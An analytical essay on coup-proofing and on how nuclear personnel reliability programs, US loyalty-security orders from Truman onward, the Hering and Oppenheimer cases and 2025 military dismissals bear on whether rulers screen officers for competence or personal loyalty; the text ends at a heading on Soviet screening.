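A ruler who faces several dangers has to decide which one to build his army against. Talmadge argued that rulers almost always give priority to coups, because a coup can remove a ruler before he can respond, whereas insurgencies, protests and most wars give him time to adapt. She therefore expects rulers who fear coups to weaken their armies in several ways besides promoting loyalists. They may ban live-fire exercises, limit training near the capital, move commanders frequently between posts and make officers ask headquarters before taking even small tactical decisions.

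Rulers who have little fear of a coup can promote on merit, train their troops hard and let commanders in the field make decisions. But a good army is expensive, so they may choose not to build one if they face no foreign threat and have no plans to invade anyone.

Nobody can observe a ruler's fears directly, so Talmadge suggests two ways of estimating them in advance. The first is to assess the strength of the regime's political institutions. Military dictatorships and regimes built around one man are especially vulnerable to coups, while single-party states can be about as safe as stable democracies. The second is to examine the history of relations between the country's rulers and its army, particularly past coups.

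Good statistical evidence supports looking at past coups. The economist Martin Gassebner and his co-authors tested 66 proposed causes of coups on monthly data from 164 countries between 1952 and 2011, using more than three million versions of their statistical model. Earlier coups, slow economic growth and other political violence stood out as causes. None of these is a trait of an individual officer, so a ruler who screens officers one by one may miss much of what makes a coup likely, including a recession that turns contented officers against him.

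Talmadge compared North and South Vietnam between 1954 and 1975 as a first test of her theory. Both faced a dangerous war, but the army of North Vietnam, a single-party state, came much closer to her description of an army organized for war. She called the comparison a "plausibility probe", and two countries can't show how well the theory fits others.

One of her own examples, however, suggests that a strong party does not always reassure its leader. She lists the Soviet Union from 1937 to 1941, a single-party state, among the countries whose armies were organized to prevent coups.

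### Evidence from the laboratory and from whole countries

The political scientist Andrew Bausch studied the choice between loyal and able generals in a laboratory experiment published in 2018. Participants formed groups that fought a war in every round, and each group's leader chose which general would command. Sometimes the general most likely to win came from outside the leader's own subgroup, and choosing a more loyal general from within it raised the risk of defeat. All members of the group shared equally in the benefits of victory, so a poor choice also hurt the leader.

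Bausch compared groups in which a general could attempt a coup with groups that elected their leaders and groups in which the leader never changed. Leaders who faced possible coups were more likely to choose loyal generals. In a second version, where generals gained skill by fighting even when they lost, these leaders were more likely to rotate their generals. Rotation kept any one general from becoming too powerful, but it lost the experience they had gained.

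These results count against McMahon and Slantchev's argument, because leaders gave up military strength even though nobody disagreed about how dangerous the enemy was. McMahon and Slantchev could reply that a real ruler can instead keep the ablest general and cut his resources. The experiment also included so few decisions that individuals could affect the results. In the condition with elected leaders, 21 choices were not best for the group, and one leader made 6 of them. Without that leader, the share of best choices rises to 92 percent.

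Participants judged loyalty by past behavior as well as by subgroup. When a general from the leader's own subgroup had attempted a coup, the leader became less likely to appoint that general again. A ruler who survives a coup attempt can thus use what he has seen of someone's behavior to correct a judgment based on group membership.

Rulers who protect themselves against coups may make civil war more likely. Powell (2017) studied authoritarian regimes around the world from 1971 to 2011. He found that heavily coup-proofed regimes were considerably more likely to experience civil war when the risk of a coup was high, but that coup-proofing made no difference when the risk was low.

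Powell argues that rulers often let the regular army decay but keep well-armed units to protect themselves. A ruler who fears a coup hesitates to send those units away to fight rebels, which gives the rebels an opportunity. This would explain why the added risk of rebellion appears mainly in countries at high risk of coups. However, these countries may also have other problems that encourage rebellion, so the pattern alone can't prove his explanation.

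*Recouping after Coup-Proofing* presents worldwide evidence from 1970 to 2001 that leaders who had coup-proofed their armies made up for the armies' weakness by forming alliances and pursuing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Coup-proofing included limiting communication between branches of the armed forces as well as promoting officers for loyalty, so the finding does not isolate the effect of promotion. Still, it suggests that a ruler who chooses loyal officers over able ones may come to depend more on weapons that require very reliable people.

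### Weighing a loyal candidate against a reliable one

A simple calculation can show when a ruler would prefer the loyal candidate. (The formula and its numbers are illustrative and do not come from any of the studies.) Suppose he must fill one post with either a reliable officer who has no special attachment to him or a less reliable loyalist. He worries that the appointee might fail badly at the job or might defect, in which case the ruler would lose power.

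Let *d* be the chance of defection and *f* the chance of a serious failure, with *R* for the reliable candidate and *L* for the loyal one. *C* is what losing power would cost the ruler, and *F* is what a serious failure would cost him. His expected loss is *d*R·*C* + *f*R·*F* with the reliable candidate and *d*L·*C* + *f*L·*F* with the loyal one. He prefers the loyal candidate when

(*d*R − *d*L)·*C* > (*f*L − *f*R)·*F*.

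The left side is what he gains from a lower risk of defection, and the right side is what he loses from a higher risk of failure.

Suppose the reliable candidate has a 5 percent chance of defecting and a 1 percent chance of failing, while the loyal candidate has a 1 percent chance of defecting and a 5 percent chance of failing. The ruler counts losing power as a loss of 100.

| Cost of a serious failure (*F*) | Expected loss, reliable candidate | Expected loss, loyal candidate | Ruler's choice |
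|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.2 | 2.0 | Loyal |
| 150 | 6.5 | 8.5 | Reliable |

With these chances, the ruler would be indifferent at *F* = 100, when a serious failure would be exactly as bad for him as losing power. He may well choose a loyalist to command a parade regiment, since a bungled parade would do him little harm, but he should be much more careful in choosing who maintains his nuclear warheads.

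Hiring for loyalty is less attractive when candidates can fake it. If *F* is 20, its advantage disappears once the people who pass the ruler's loyalty screen have a 4.2 percent chance of defecting instead of 1 percent. They would still be less likely to defect than the reliable candidate, but not by enough to make up for their failures. A ruler who can't tell real loyalists from pretenders may therefore be better off hiring for reliability, even if he cares mostly about staying in power.

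The theories discussed above disagree about the values that belong in the formula. Egorov and Sonin give a reason to expect abler people to have a higher *d*. For Paine, *d* has to include the chance that an officer will stand aside during an uprising. If McMahon and Slantchev are right that a ruler can find someone from a privileged group who is just as able as the reliable candidate, then *f*L equals *f*R, and he can have loyalty without paying for it in failures. (The values could change again if machines took over most of the work.)

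*C* and *F* also measure harm to the ruler alone, even though others may suffer most. If an accident at a weapons depot kills thousands of people in a distant province, the ruler may only face a difficult month and have to dismiss a minister. He might put *F* at 20, while people living near the depot would put it at 150 or far higher. He would then choose the loyalist, whereas they would choose the reliable officer from the same two candidates.

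## How a reliability screen can become a loyalty screen

A ruler who wants loyal officers in his missile silos can keep a reliability program's forms, clinicians and interviews and change only what commanders look for. At least four criteria in the US Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) leave room for this: "allegiance to the United States", "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty", vulnerability to blackmail, and the rule that a commander must remove anyone in whose reliability he has lost confidence. All four have a sensible purpose, but a commander could apply each politically without changing its wording.

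### Four criteria and their political readings

A foreign agent can pass every medical and financial check, so the program has good reason to ask about allegiance. An earlier Department of Defense directive, *Nuclear Weapon Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (1993), treated allegiance as a form of reliability and required "individual reliability for allegiance" alongside trustworthiness and good conduct. But a commander who equates the president with the country could hold an officer's criticism of the president against her. The current Department of Defense manual lists what should worry or reassure him about debt, drink and seven other matters, but not about allegiance. Security officials apply separate standards when they decide on her clearance. Within the program, her main protection is that the criterion names the United States, not its government.

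The requirement of a positive attitude is easiest to defend when someone says he could not do the job. In 1970 a lieutenant named VanderMolen, in training as a missile launch officer, told a counsellor that because of his moral convictions he did not believe he could launch missiles if ordered to. He had not volunteered for missile duty and had not understood what it involved until he took the course. The counsellor thought he was sincere and could do well in a job outside the reliability program, and a commander could follow that advice without knowing how the lieutenant voted. The counsellor's report appears in the federal appeals court ruling *Vandermolen v. Stetson* (D.C. Circuit, 1977).

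A commander could also interpret a positive attitude as never questioning anything. The manual lists "poor attitude or lack of motivation" under emotional, mental and personality disorders, and the form for the annual report has a heading for those disorders but none for attitude. An officer removed for asking awkward questions might therefore appear in the statistics as a psychiatric case. Abrams's figures had a separate category for attitude from 1978 to 1989, so they showed removals for attitude more clearly. Under the manual, the commander is supposed to have such people screened medically and psychologically, so a clinician could find that nothing is wrong with the officer.

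The manual's concern with secrets that invite blackmail makes sense for a hidden affair or a gambling debt. But where a regime can end people's careers for belonging to an opposition party, members have a reason to hide their membership. A commander could then truthfully report that they are open to blackmail, even though the regime's own punishment created that vulnerability. The manual forbids commanders to count sexual orientation against anyone, but it has no similar rule for lawful political activity.

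An officer can protect herself from blackmail by telling her commander the secret only if she has nothing to fear from him. If he is looking for members of the opposition, she has identified herself as one. PRP members must also agree to let officials review records such as their police files and credit reports. These records would be as useful to a superior who wanted to pressure them as to a foreign spy. The department requires officials to protect personal information from unauthorized use, but their superiors decide what is authorized. A ruler may even prefer an officer with a shameful secret, as long as the ruler is the only other person who knows it.

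The loss-of-confidence rule is useful because it lets a commander remove an officer who has become, for example, evasive and careless before something goes wrong. But the ground for removal is the commander's own opinion, so the officer can hardly prove it false. Removal is also mandatory once he says he has lost confidence, so he can present a personal choice as a rule he had to follow. A superior who wants the officer gone needs only to persuade the commander or replace him with someone more willing.

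### What the safeguards leave open

Any decertification requires written reasons and a second review, which help protect officers against misuse of these criteria. As a further protection, the services may not add their own requirements to the program. A general could not, for example, start asking missile crews how they voted as part of PRP.

The manual does not say how detailed the written reasons must be, so a commander might satisfy the requirement by writing only that he had lost confidence in her. The rules on written reasons and second review apply only to people who are already certified. If a commander turns someone down before certification, which the department calls disqualification, the manual requires due process but leaves the details to the service.

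Suspension is even easier to misuse. It can last up to a year, and the manual requires no second signature. The standard form for the annual report counts decertifications but not suspensions or disqualifications, so a ruler could keep hundreds of officers away from the weapons for months without any of them appearing in the figures for removals.

The ban on extra requirements binds the services and their units, but not the department's leaders, who write the manual. They could add a political criterion, although people would probably notice, because the department publishes the manual and its parent instruction, which President and the Bomb summarizes. Telling commanders to interpret "allegiance" more strictly would be more discreet, since it adds no written requirement. The distinction between a permitted procedure and a forbidden requirement isn't sharp. For example, the Air Force automatically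 removes people after a substantiated positive drug test, even though such a test is not on the manual's list of mandatory grounds.

A ruler could influence the screening without winning over every commander, because a reviewing official must screen and certify each commander before that commander can certify anyone else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 20 reviewing officials, each responsible for 10 commanders, and that each commander certifies 100 people. By appointing 20 loyalists as reviewing officials, the ruler could influence the selection of 20,000 people, as long as those officials choose commanders who share their aims.

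### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Major Harold Hering was training as a missile launch officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. He had flown rescue helicopters into live fire during several tours in Vietnam and expected a promotion to lieutenant colonel, according to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011).

In Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), Hering said he was satisfied with the checks on launch crews, in which two officers decode an order separately and confirm it with each other. But a discussion of pre-emptive strikes made him wonder who checked the president, a question the course had not covered. He said he asked the instructor after class, and the instructor told him to put the question in writing.

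In his letter, Hering wrote that he had some doubt whether he might one day have to launch because of an "invalid, unlawful order". He said he would turn his key if ordered to, but with "a conflict of conscience", because he would have to put "blind faith" in one man's judgment.

The Air Force took Hering out of training about six days before graduation. His superiors told him to have more faith in the country's leaders and said he had no "need to know" the answer. At one meeting, a military judge offered to tear up the question so that everyone could forget it, but Hering still wanted it answered. He eventually asked for a different assignment. Instead, the Air Force withheld his promotion, and a board of inquiry recommended his discharge. He left the service in 1975.

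The Air Force thus made two separate decisions about him, neither of them officially political. The first was to disqualify him from missile duty, which he recorded in his journal in 1973. The historian Alex Wellerstein describes the journal in *The President and the Bomb, Part III* (2017) and thinks the case reveals a lot about what "reliability" means for nuclear personnel. The second was to discharge him, formally for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership, according to published accounts.

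The Air Force had a better argument than "need to know". Two officers in an underground capsule see a coded order and have minutes to act on it. Even if they knew every check in Washington, they could not tell whether the president had good reasons. If crews decided for themselves which orders to trust, a valid order might not be carried out, and an enemy who knew this might be less afraid to attack. A detailed answer about who can stop a launch, and how, would also help that enemy. Air Force doctrine from 2015, which Wellerstein quotes, calls the use of nuclear weapons "a political decision and not a military one". On this view, politicians have to restrain a president, and an officer who wants to do so himself is unsuited to launch duty.

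Hering replied that his oath required him to carry out only lawful orders, so he did have a need to know, "because I am a human being". He was asking whether anyone checked the president's decision before it reached him, not claiming a right to judge each order himself. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger may have shared his concern. Slate repeats a report that Schlesinger was so worried about President Nixon's behavior that he asked officers to check with him first if they received unusual orders from Nixon.

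If Schlesinger did so, he was improvising. Wellerstein concluded, from the 2015 doctrine and an interview with former Defense Secretary William Perry, that the secretary has no formal place in the chain of command for a nuclear launch. The president's order goes through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the forces, and Perry said that a secretary's objection would have no legal force. There may have been no formal check on the president's order, which could explain why nobody wanted to give Hering an honest answer.

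The Air Force could reasonably keep an officer who had declared doubts off a missile crew, although Hering, unlike VanderMolen, had said he would turn the key. Discharging Hering is much harder to justify, since he was a decorated helicopter pilot who had asked for other work. The Air Force says today that losing certification is not a punishment. The department's 1993 directive said the same, although its current manual does not. Hering's treatment, twenty years before the directive, fell well short of that standard.

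None of these accounts suggests that the Air Force cared which party Hering supported, and it would probably have treated him the same way under another president. In that sense he did not fail a loyalty screen. But his superiors expected him to trust whoever held the office and not to ask what would happen if that person gave an unlawful order. This is closer to allegiance to a ruler than allegiance to the state. The details come mostly from Hering himself and from sympathetic writers, one of whom dedicated a book to him, so some of them might look different in the Air Force's records.

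His doubts were apparently not unusual. *Tilley v. United States* (Claims Court, 1989) concerned another officer, whom the Air Force discharged in 1981 after a board of inquiry. A lieutenant colonel testified that concerns about using nuclear weapons are common among people in missile training. If he was right, commanders cannot remove everyone who has such concerns, so they have to choose whom to remove and could do so on political grounds.

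### Why the same tools serve both purposes

Interviews, background checks and reports from colleagues produce facts about a person, and officials then decide which facts matter. If commanders started to treat jokes about the president as a sign of unreliability, the existing duty to report colleagues would immediately cover those jokes, and the president would have a network of informers without recruiting anyone.

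The polygraph is just as easy to redirect. It measures bodily reactions, such as breathing, pulse and sweating, while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner can ask about contacts with foreign spies or about the last election. In the US program, only the rule restricting examiners to counterintelligence topics keeps the polygraph from becoming a political test.

When examiners use a polygraph to look for something very rare, most of the people it flags are harmless, as with a psychological test for potential killers. In its 2003 report on the polygraph, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, used the example of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. If the test catches 80 percent of the spies and wrongly flags 16 percent of everyone else, it flags 8 spies and about 1,598 innocent employees.

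| | Spies | Honest employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| Cleared | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only about one in 200 people flagged would be a spy, because honest employees outnumber spies by 999 to 1. Examiners could reduce false alarms by requiring a stronger reaction before they fail anyone. If only 0.4 percent of honest employees failed, there would be about 40 false alarms, but a test of this quality would catch only about 2 of the 10 spies.

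The agency has to decide what to do about the 1,606 people who failed. It can't sensibly dismiss them all, and fully investigating each would take a long time. Suppose 40 percent of employees support the opposition, and officials dismiss only the opposition supporters who failed the test. About 640 people would lose their jobs, and roughly 3 of them would be spies. An outsider who inspected their files would find a failed polygraph in every one and might conclude that politics had nothing to do with the dismissals.

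The ruler could also have the examiner ask employees directly whether they secretly support the opposition. If the test were as accurate as before, it would flag 3,200 of the 4,000 supporters and 960 of the other 6,000 employees, so 77 percent of those flagged would be supporters. The test might be less accurate on this question. But at the same accuracy, a test that is nearly useless for finding a handful of spies would be fairly good at finding political opponents, because there are so many more of them.

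### Tests an outsider can apply

An outsider therefore learns little about which kind of screen a country has from its use of interviews, informers or polygraphs. The questions in this table are more useful.

| Question | Reliability screening | Loyalty screening | The US program |
|---|---|---|---|
| To whom do people owe allegiance? | The country and its laws | A leader, family or party | The United States |
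| Are the criteria public? | Yes, with guidance on how to apply them | No, or officials use unwritten ones | Yes, but with no guidance on allegiance |
| Who decides? | Someone responsible for the unit's work | Party officials or the ruler's own circle | The unit's commander |
| Is there an appeal? | Yes, to someone independent | No, or only to the ruler's appointees | A review higher up the same chain of command |
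| What do removals follow? | Conduct | Affiliation | Conduct, according to the official categories |
| What happens to someone who questions an unlawful order? | An answer or a different job | The end of a career | Hering lost his career |

A ruler can publish fair criteria and allow appeals while ignoring both in practice, so the pattern of removals is usually better evidence than the rules. Suppose the police catch 100 missile officers who support the government and 100 who support the opposition driving drunk. Commanders remove 20 of the government's supporters and 80 of the opposition's. Every removal has a real, documented cause, but unless the opposition's supporters had worse records, affiliation clearly made a difference. A reviewer who read only the files of the removed officers would miss this, because she would also need to know about the officers who drove drunk and kept their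 jobs.

Outsiders will rarely have such data, and the US reports do not record anyone's politics, but the timing of removals may help. If removals rise sharply after a new leader takes office, without a similar rise in arrests, debts or failed drug tests, the leader may be purging people. A sudden increase in removals for loss of confidence would be especially suspicious, because commanders need no outside evidence for them.

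How people who question orders are treated matters most in a crisis. *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization*, published by the Air Force's Air University, argues that senior officers would not go along with an illegal nuclear attack. It predicts that if a president dismissed one officer after another until he found someone willing to validate the order, news would spread and the situation would probably calm down quickly. Wellerstein is less optimistic. He trusts the military not to carry out an obviously deranged order, but he doesn't trust it to stop a merely ill-advised one that arrives with the right codes.

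The Air University argument also depends on the president having to dismiss people during the crisis, when others could see it. If screening had already removed everyone who asks questions like Hering's, the first officer the president called might obey. An outsider can look for this danger years in advance by finding out what happened to trainees who asked such questions.

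## What the United States screened for, from 1947 to 2026

The main federal screening rules from 1947 to 1995 required officials to look for allegiance to the United States or its government, whereas Major Hering's superiors wanted him to trust the president. Over those decades presidents added other requirements, and it became easier for people to lose their jobs without anyone doubting their loyalty. The dismissals of senior officers in 2025 are harder to classify, because the president used his general power to remove officers rather than a screening rule.

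| Period | People covered | What officials had to decide | Allegiance sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1953 | Civilian employees | Whether the person was disloyal | To the Government of the United States |
| From 1953 | Civilian employees | Whether employing the person was safe for national security | To the United States |
| From the early 1960s | People who work with nuclear weapons | Whether the person was reliable enough for the job | To the United States |
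| From 1995 | People with access to classified information | Whether the person was loyal, reliable and hard to coerce | To the United States |
| 2025 | Senior officers | Whether to keep them in their posts | To the administration, according to critics |

### Truman's loyalty test

President Harry Truman set up the first general loyalty program for federal employees in March 1947. He ordered an investigation of everyone entering a civilian job in the executive branch and made the head of each agency personally responsible for removing disloyal employees. The standard in the Truman Library's *Executive Order 9835* required reasonable grounds to believe that someone was "disloyal to the Government of the United States".

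Officials could consider spying, treason, calls for violent revolution, certain leaks and work on behalf of another government. They could also consider membership of, or "sympathetic association" with, any group that the Attorney General had designated as totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive. Drinking, debt and mental illness were not on the list, so a loyalty board had no reason to question a loyal employee about them, though it might well question one who had once joined a designated group.

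Accused employees had fairly strong rights. They received written charges and could bring a lawyer and witnesses to a hearing before at least three representatives of their agency. They could then appeal to the agency's head, and after that to a national Loyalty Review Board for an advisory opinion. But investigators could withhold the names of confidential informants, so an employee might have to answer an accusation without knowing who had made it.

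Officials investigated more than three million employees under the program and dismissed just over 300, or about one in 10,000. That could mean that very few employees were disloyal, that disloyal ones resigned first, or that investigators failed to find them.

In 1951 Truman's *Executive Order 10241* (Truman Library) lowered the bar for dismissal to "a reasonable doubt" about someone's loyalty. An official who thought a clerk was probably loyal but wasn't sure would have kept her under the old standard and could now dismiss her. John Peters, a medical professor who advised the government part-time, had been cleared by his agency's board in 1949. After the change, the Loyalty Review Board had his case reopened, according to the Supreme Court ruling on FindLaw.

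### Eisenhower adds character and coercion

Dwight Eisenhower promised in his 1952 campaign to rid the government of communists, and his party's platform pledged to appoint "only persons of unquestioned loyalty". *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online history of the physicist's case, describes these promises. As president, however, he went well beyond loyalty. Eisenhower (1953), in *Executive Order 10450*, revoked Truman's order and told agencies to employ people only if this was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". He kept nearly all of Truman's grounds for suspecting disloyalty and put new ones ahead of them:

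- unreliable or untrustworthy behavior
- deliberate lies or omissions about important facts
- crime, "immoral" conduct, heavy drinking, drug addiction or "sexual perversion"
- serious mental illness without good evidence of a cure
- anything that might let someone coerce or pressure the employee

A good argument for the change was that a foreign spy can get secrets from a loyal employee by getting him drunk or threatening him, and Truman's boards did not screen for vulnerability to either. Eisenhower also told agencies to match the depth of each investigation to the harm someone in the post could do, much as the nuclear program now distinguishes between critical and controlled posts.

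But he also weakened the protections. The head of each agency now decided cases, and the Loyalty Review Board stopped accepting new appeals. Once an agency had dismissed someone under the order, no other agency could hire that person without a formal finding that this was safe. A typist dismissed for drinking too much therefore faced the same barrier as a suspected spy. In 1957, the Commission on Government Security wanted to end this kind of confusion.

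*Executive Order 10548* (Eisenhower, 1954) soon revised the rule on mental illness. The new wording, which appears in Who Built America?'s *Executive Order 10450*, required agencies to consider whether "competent medical authority" thought an illness might seriously affect someone's judgment or reliability, and whether the effect would last. The nuclear program still uses the term "competent medical authority" for its clinicians.

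### Blackmail and the exclusion of homosexual employees

Officials used the danger of blackmail to justify removing homosexual employees. A U.S. Senate investigating subcommittee made this argument in its 1950 report, *Employment of Homosexuals and Other Sex Perverts in Government*. The subcommittee counted 4,954 cases of alleged homosexuality or other "sex perversion" that the government had handled since January 1947, 4,380 in the armed forces and 574 in civilian agencies. Its main example of successful blackmail was an Austrian intelligence officer from before the First World War.

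In 1953, Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450 included "sexual perversion" in its list of security criteria, which people commonly understood to include any homosexual behavior. Over the next twenty years, agencies investigated and dismissed "many thousands" of gay, lesbian and bisexual employees because of the order, according to OutHistory's *President Eisenhower issues Executive Order 10450*.

The blackmail argument was partly circular. An employee kept his secret partly because the government would dismiss him if it found out. If the government had stopped dismissing people for this reason, a blackmailer would have had less to threaten him with, though the employee might still have feared the police or his family finding out.

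Fear of blackmail can't have been the only motive for dismissing gay employees. Eisenhower listed "sexual perversion" and vulnerability to coercion as separate grounds, so an agency could dismiss a man who lived openly with his partner even if nobody could blackmail him.

President Bill Clinton changed the rule in *Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995), which covered access to classified information. He forbade officials to draw any conclusion about an employee's fitness from sexual orientation alone. They could still ask whether someone was hiding an affair, whatever the sex of the other person.

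### The Oppenheimer hearing

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos that built the first atomic bombs. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The history of the case, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, reports that the FBI thought many of Borden's charges were distorted but still considered Oppenheimer a serious threat. President Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets on 3 December.

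By then Oppenheimer had powerful opponents. In 1949 a committee that he chaired had advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Lewis Strauss wanted the bomb, and Oppenheimer had humiliated him at a congressional hearing. Strauss became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1953. He told Eisenhower that he could not do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the atomic program.

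A three-man board under Gordon Gray, a university president, heard the case in April and May 1954. All three members found that Oppenheimer was a "loyal citizen" and discreet with secrets. If loyalty had been the only consideration, they wrote, they would have recommended restoring his clearance. But Gray and Thomas Morgan, an industrialist, voted against it on four grounds, which appear in Papers Past's *Dr. Oppenheimer Suspended*, a press report from that June:

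- serious disregard for the requirements of the security system
- susceptibility to influence
- "disturbing" conduct in the hydrogen bomb program
- a lack of candor in his testimony to the board

According to TIME's *The Atom*, the board was willing to excuse Oppenheimer's communist connections from before he took over the bomb project, partly because of strong evidence of his "deep devotion to his country". It could not excuse what it called the "arrogance of his own judgment" about other people's loyalty, apparently meaning that he kept seeing friends security officials distrusted. Gray and Morgan held that any doubt had to count against him.

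Most of these are reliability grounds, and lying to officials would count against a missile officer today. The complaint about the hydrogen bomb is harder to defend. Gray and Morgan doubted whether Oppenheimer should take part in future defense programs if he showed "the same attitudes". Ward Evans, the scientist on the board, dissented and called the board's decision "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country". Lloyd Garrison, one of Oppenheimer's lawyers, asked how a scientist could risk advising the government if a later board might judge his enthusiasm for an official program. A missile officer might raise the same objection to the "positive attitude" that commanders must look for.

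The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) made the final decision on 29 June and denied Oppenheimer access. The majority pointed out that the law required them to judge "character, associations, and loyalty", so a loyal man could still fail. They found "fundamental defects" in his character and gave six examples of false or contradictory statements.

The most serious involved his friend Haakon Chevalier, who had approached him on behalf of the Soviet consulate. Oppenheimer waited eight months, until 1943, to tell security officers about the approach, and then refused for almost four more months to name Chevalier. In 1954 he swore that he had made up the detailed story he told one of those officers. He had also visited Chevalier in Paris as recently as December 1953.

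The majority claimed that neither they nor Gray's board had attached importance to Oppenheimer's opinions on the hydrogen bomb. This is hard to reconcile with the board's third ground, although Gray and Morgan could reply that they had judged his conduct rather than his opinions.

Commissioner Thomas Murray also voted against clearance, but for a different reason. In his separate opinion, published with the Atomic Energy Commission's decision, he rejected the hydrogen bomb debate as a ground for denial and treated loyalty as the main question. He traced the word "loyal" to the Latin for "lawful" and concluded that Oppenheimer had been disloyal because he disregarded the security rules. Under that definition, any deliberate breach of the rules can count as disloyalty, so the board's distinction no longer holds.

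Smyth (1954) was the only commissioner to dissent in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*. He thought Oppenheimer was "completely loyal" and not a security risk. He believed the commission had to weigh what Oppenheimer could still contribute to the country against the danger that he would let secrets reach an enemy.

In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision. She found that the commission had broken its own rules and that this had affected the fairness of the proceeding, but she did not rule on whether Oppenheimer had deserved a clearance. Wellerstein (2022), in *Oppenheimer*, called the motive for the case a sham and the hearing deliberately unfair. He also thought that it was very hard to argue that Oppenheimer had met the clearance standards of 1954, and that the commission would probably have revoked his clearance even if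 it had followed its rules. Both judgments can be right, because Oppenheimer's opponents wanted him out for political reasons but could base their case on real faults.

### Separate programs for nuclear personnel

In the early 1960s the armed forces set up reliability programs for people who worked with nuclear weapons. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, had warned in 1958 that a mentally disturbed or disobedient officer might set off a weapon without orders. A loyalty investigation would have been little use against a breakdown, because people can become seriously ill without changing their political views.

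By 1993 the Department of Defense also listed theft and sabotage among the dangers, and it required allegiance as well as emotional stability.

People who failed the nuclear program's standards had better prospects than people dismissed under Eisenhower's order, because a guard in debt, for example, could move to a job away from the weapons. The Commission on Government Security had wanted something close to this for "loyal security risks".

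Under Clinton's 1995 order, officials still assess loyalty and reliability together. With limited exceptions, they may give access to classified information only to citizens whose history shows loyalty to the United States, honesty, reliability and sound judgment, as well as freedom from "conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion". They must resolve any doubt in favor of national security, as Gray and Morgan did.

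Clinton also let people challenge a decision against them. They can learn the reasons, hire a lawyer and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. But the agency head appoints the panel and can decide the appeal personally.

The order exempts the president and vice president. The president can therefore order a launch without the finding of loyalty and sound judgment required of an officer who turns a launch key. There is a good democratic reason for the exemption, since security officials could otherwise overrule the voters. But it means personnel screening cannot provide the check on the president that Hering asked about.

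### Dismissals, polygraphs and hiring questions since 2025

On 21 February 2025, a month after returning to office, President Donald Trump dismissed General CQ Brown, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He also removed the head of the Navy, the Air Force's second-ranking officer and the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Cohn noted that earlier presidents had denied chairmen a second term but none had fired one. The chairman's fixed term overlaps presidential elections because the post is supposed to be nonpartisan.

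Cohn called the dismissals coup-proofing. She cited NBC News reporting that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had circulated a list of officers he intended to fire. Most had been close to the previous defense secretary, had worked on diversity programs or had voiced opinions Trump's allies considered out of line. Dan Caine, the retired three-star general Trump chose to replace Brown, had held none of the posts the law normally requires of a chairman, so Trump would have to waive that requirement. But Cohn described Caine as a fine officer by all accounts, so his nomination is not good evidence that Trump was giving up competence for loyalty.

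She expected the dismissals to affect lower ranks too. Officers who see that speaking up brings punishment may leave or keep quiet. This would be a particular problem in nuclear units, where commanders depend on people to report bad news about themselves and their colleagues.

The administration's defence rests largely on elected control of the military. Hegseth said he did not want the top military lawyers to act as "roadblocks" to the president's orders, and that they were not well suited to give legal advice. Cohn accepts that the president has authority to remove such senior officers. Accountability is also a real argument for elected control, since voters can hardly hold a president responsible for the armed forces if officers can quietly block his lawful policies.

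But officers who carried out the previous president's lawful policies were doing what elected control requires. Hegseth gave no specific reason to think the lawyers would obstruct a lawful order, and part of a military lawyer's job is to be a roadblock to unlawful orders. Cohn's evidence, gathered within a week of the dismissals, supports the charge that political agreement mattered. She also claims that the administration cared more about control at home than about fighting wars, but this is more speculative because it relies heavily on comparisons with other regimes.

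In March 2025 Hegseth's chief of staff, Joe Kasper, ordered an investigation of leaks at the Defense Department that could include polygraph tests. A draft plan that became public that October would have extended random polygraph tests to thousands of the department's staff. Preventing leaks is an ordinary aim of reliability screening. Whether such tests become political depends on what examiners ask and whom officials dismiss afterwards.

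The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, came closer to asking about the president himself. In its Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025, it told agencies to ask applicants for most civilian jobs how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. Even at the height of the fear of communism, Truman and Eisenhower had asked only about loyalty to the country and its government. An applicant who would carry out every lawful order despite disliking the president's priorities could have passed their tests but might do badly on this question. A defender could say the question is fair because civil servants have to carry out an elected president's policies.

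There is no clear sign that any of this has changed nuclear certification. Trump removed the officers through his power over senior posts, not through the reliability program, and the hiring question is for civilian applicants. The Defense Department's 2022 manual, still current in July 2026, requires commanders to look for allegiance to the United States. When the Energy Department set a conditional end date for its own program's regulation, it did not add a political criterion.

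The dismissals included one officer with a role in a nuclear launch: Brown, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Chairman commands no forces, but he advises the president and helps to pass on a launch order. Trump could replace Brown without changing anyone's certification. Outsiders would also find it hard to detect an unwritten change in how lower-ranking commanders interpret "allegiance".

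## What the Soviet Union screened for

The Soviet Union wanted the people who handled its nuclear weapons to be loyal to the Communist Party as well as good at their jobs. An American missile officer could vote for the opposition and still meet the requirement to be loyal to the country. The Soviet Union had no legal opposition for most of its history, and the Party directed both the government and the armed forces, so an officer who rejected the Party could hardly count as loyal to the state.

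Outsiders know far less about Soviet screening than about the American program. Abrams compared several nuclear powers in 1991 but had no written Soviet guidelines and no figures on removals. Other evidence comes mainly from secret military articles that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) obtained and translated, and from later accounts of the units that stored the warheads.

### Choosing the missile crews

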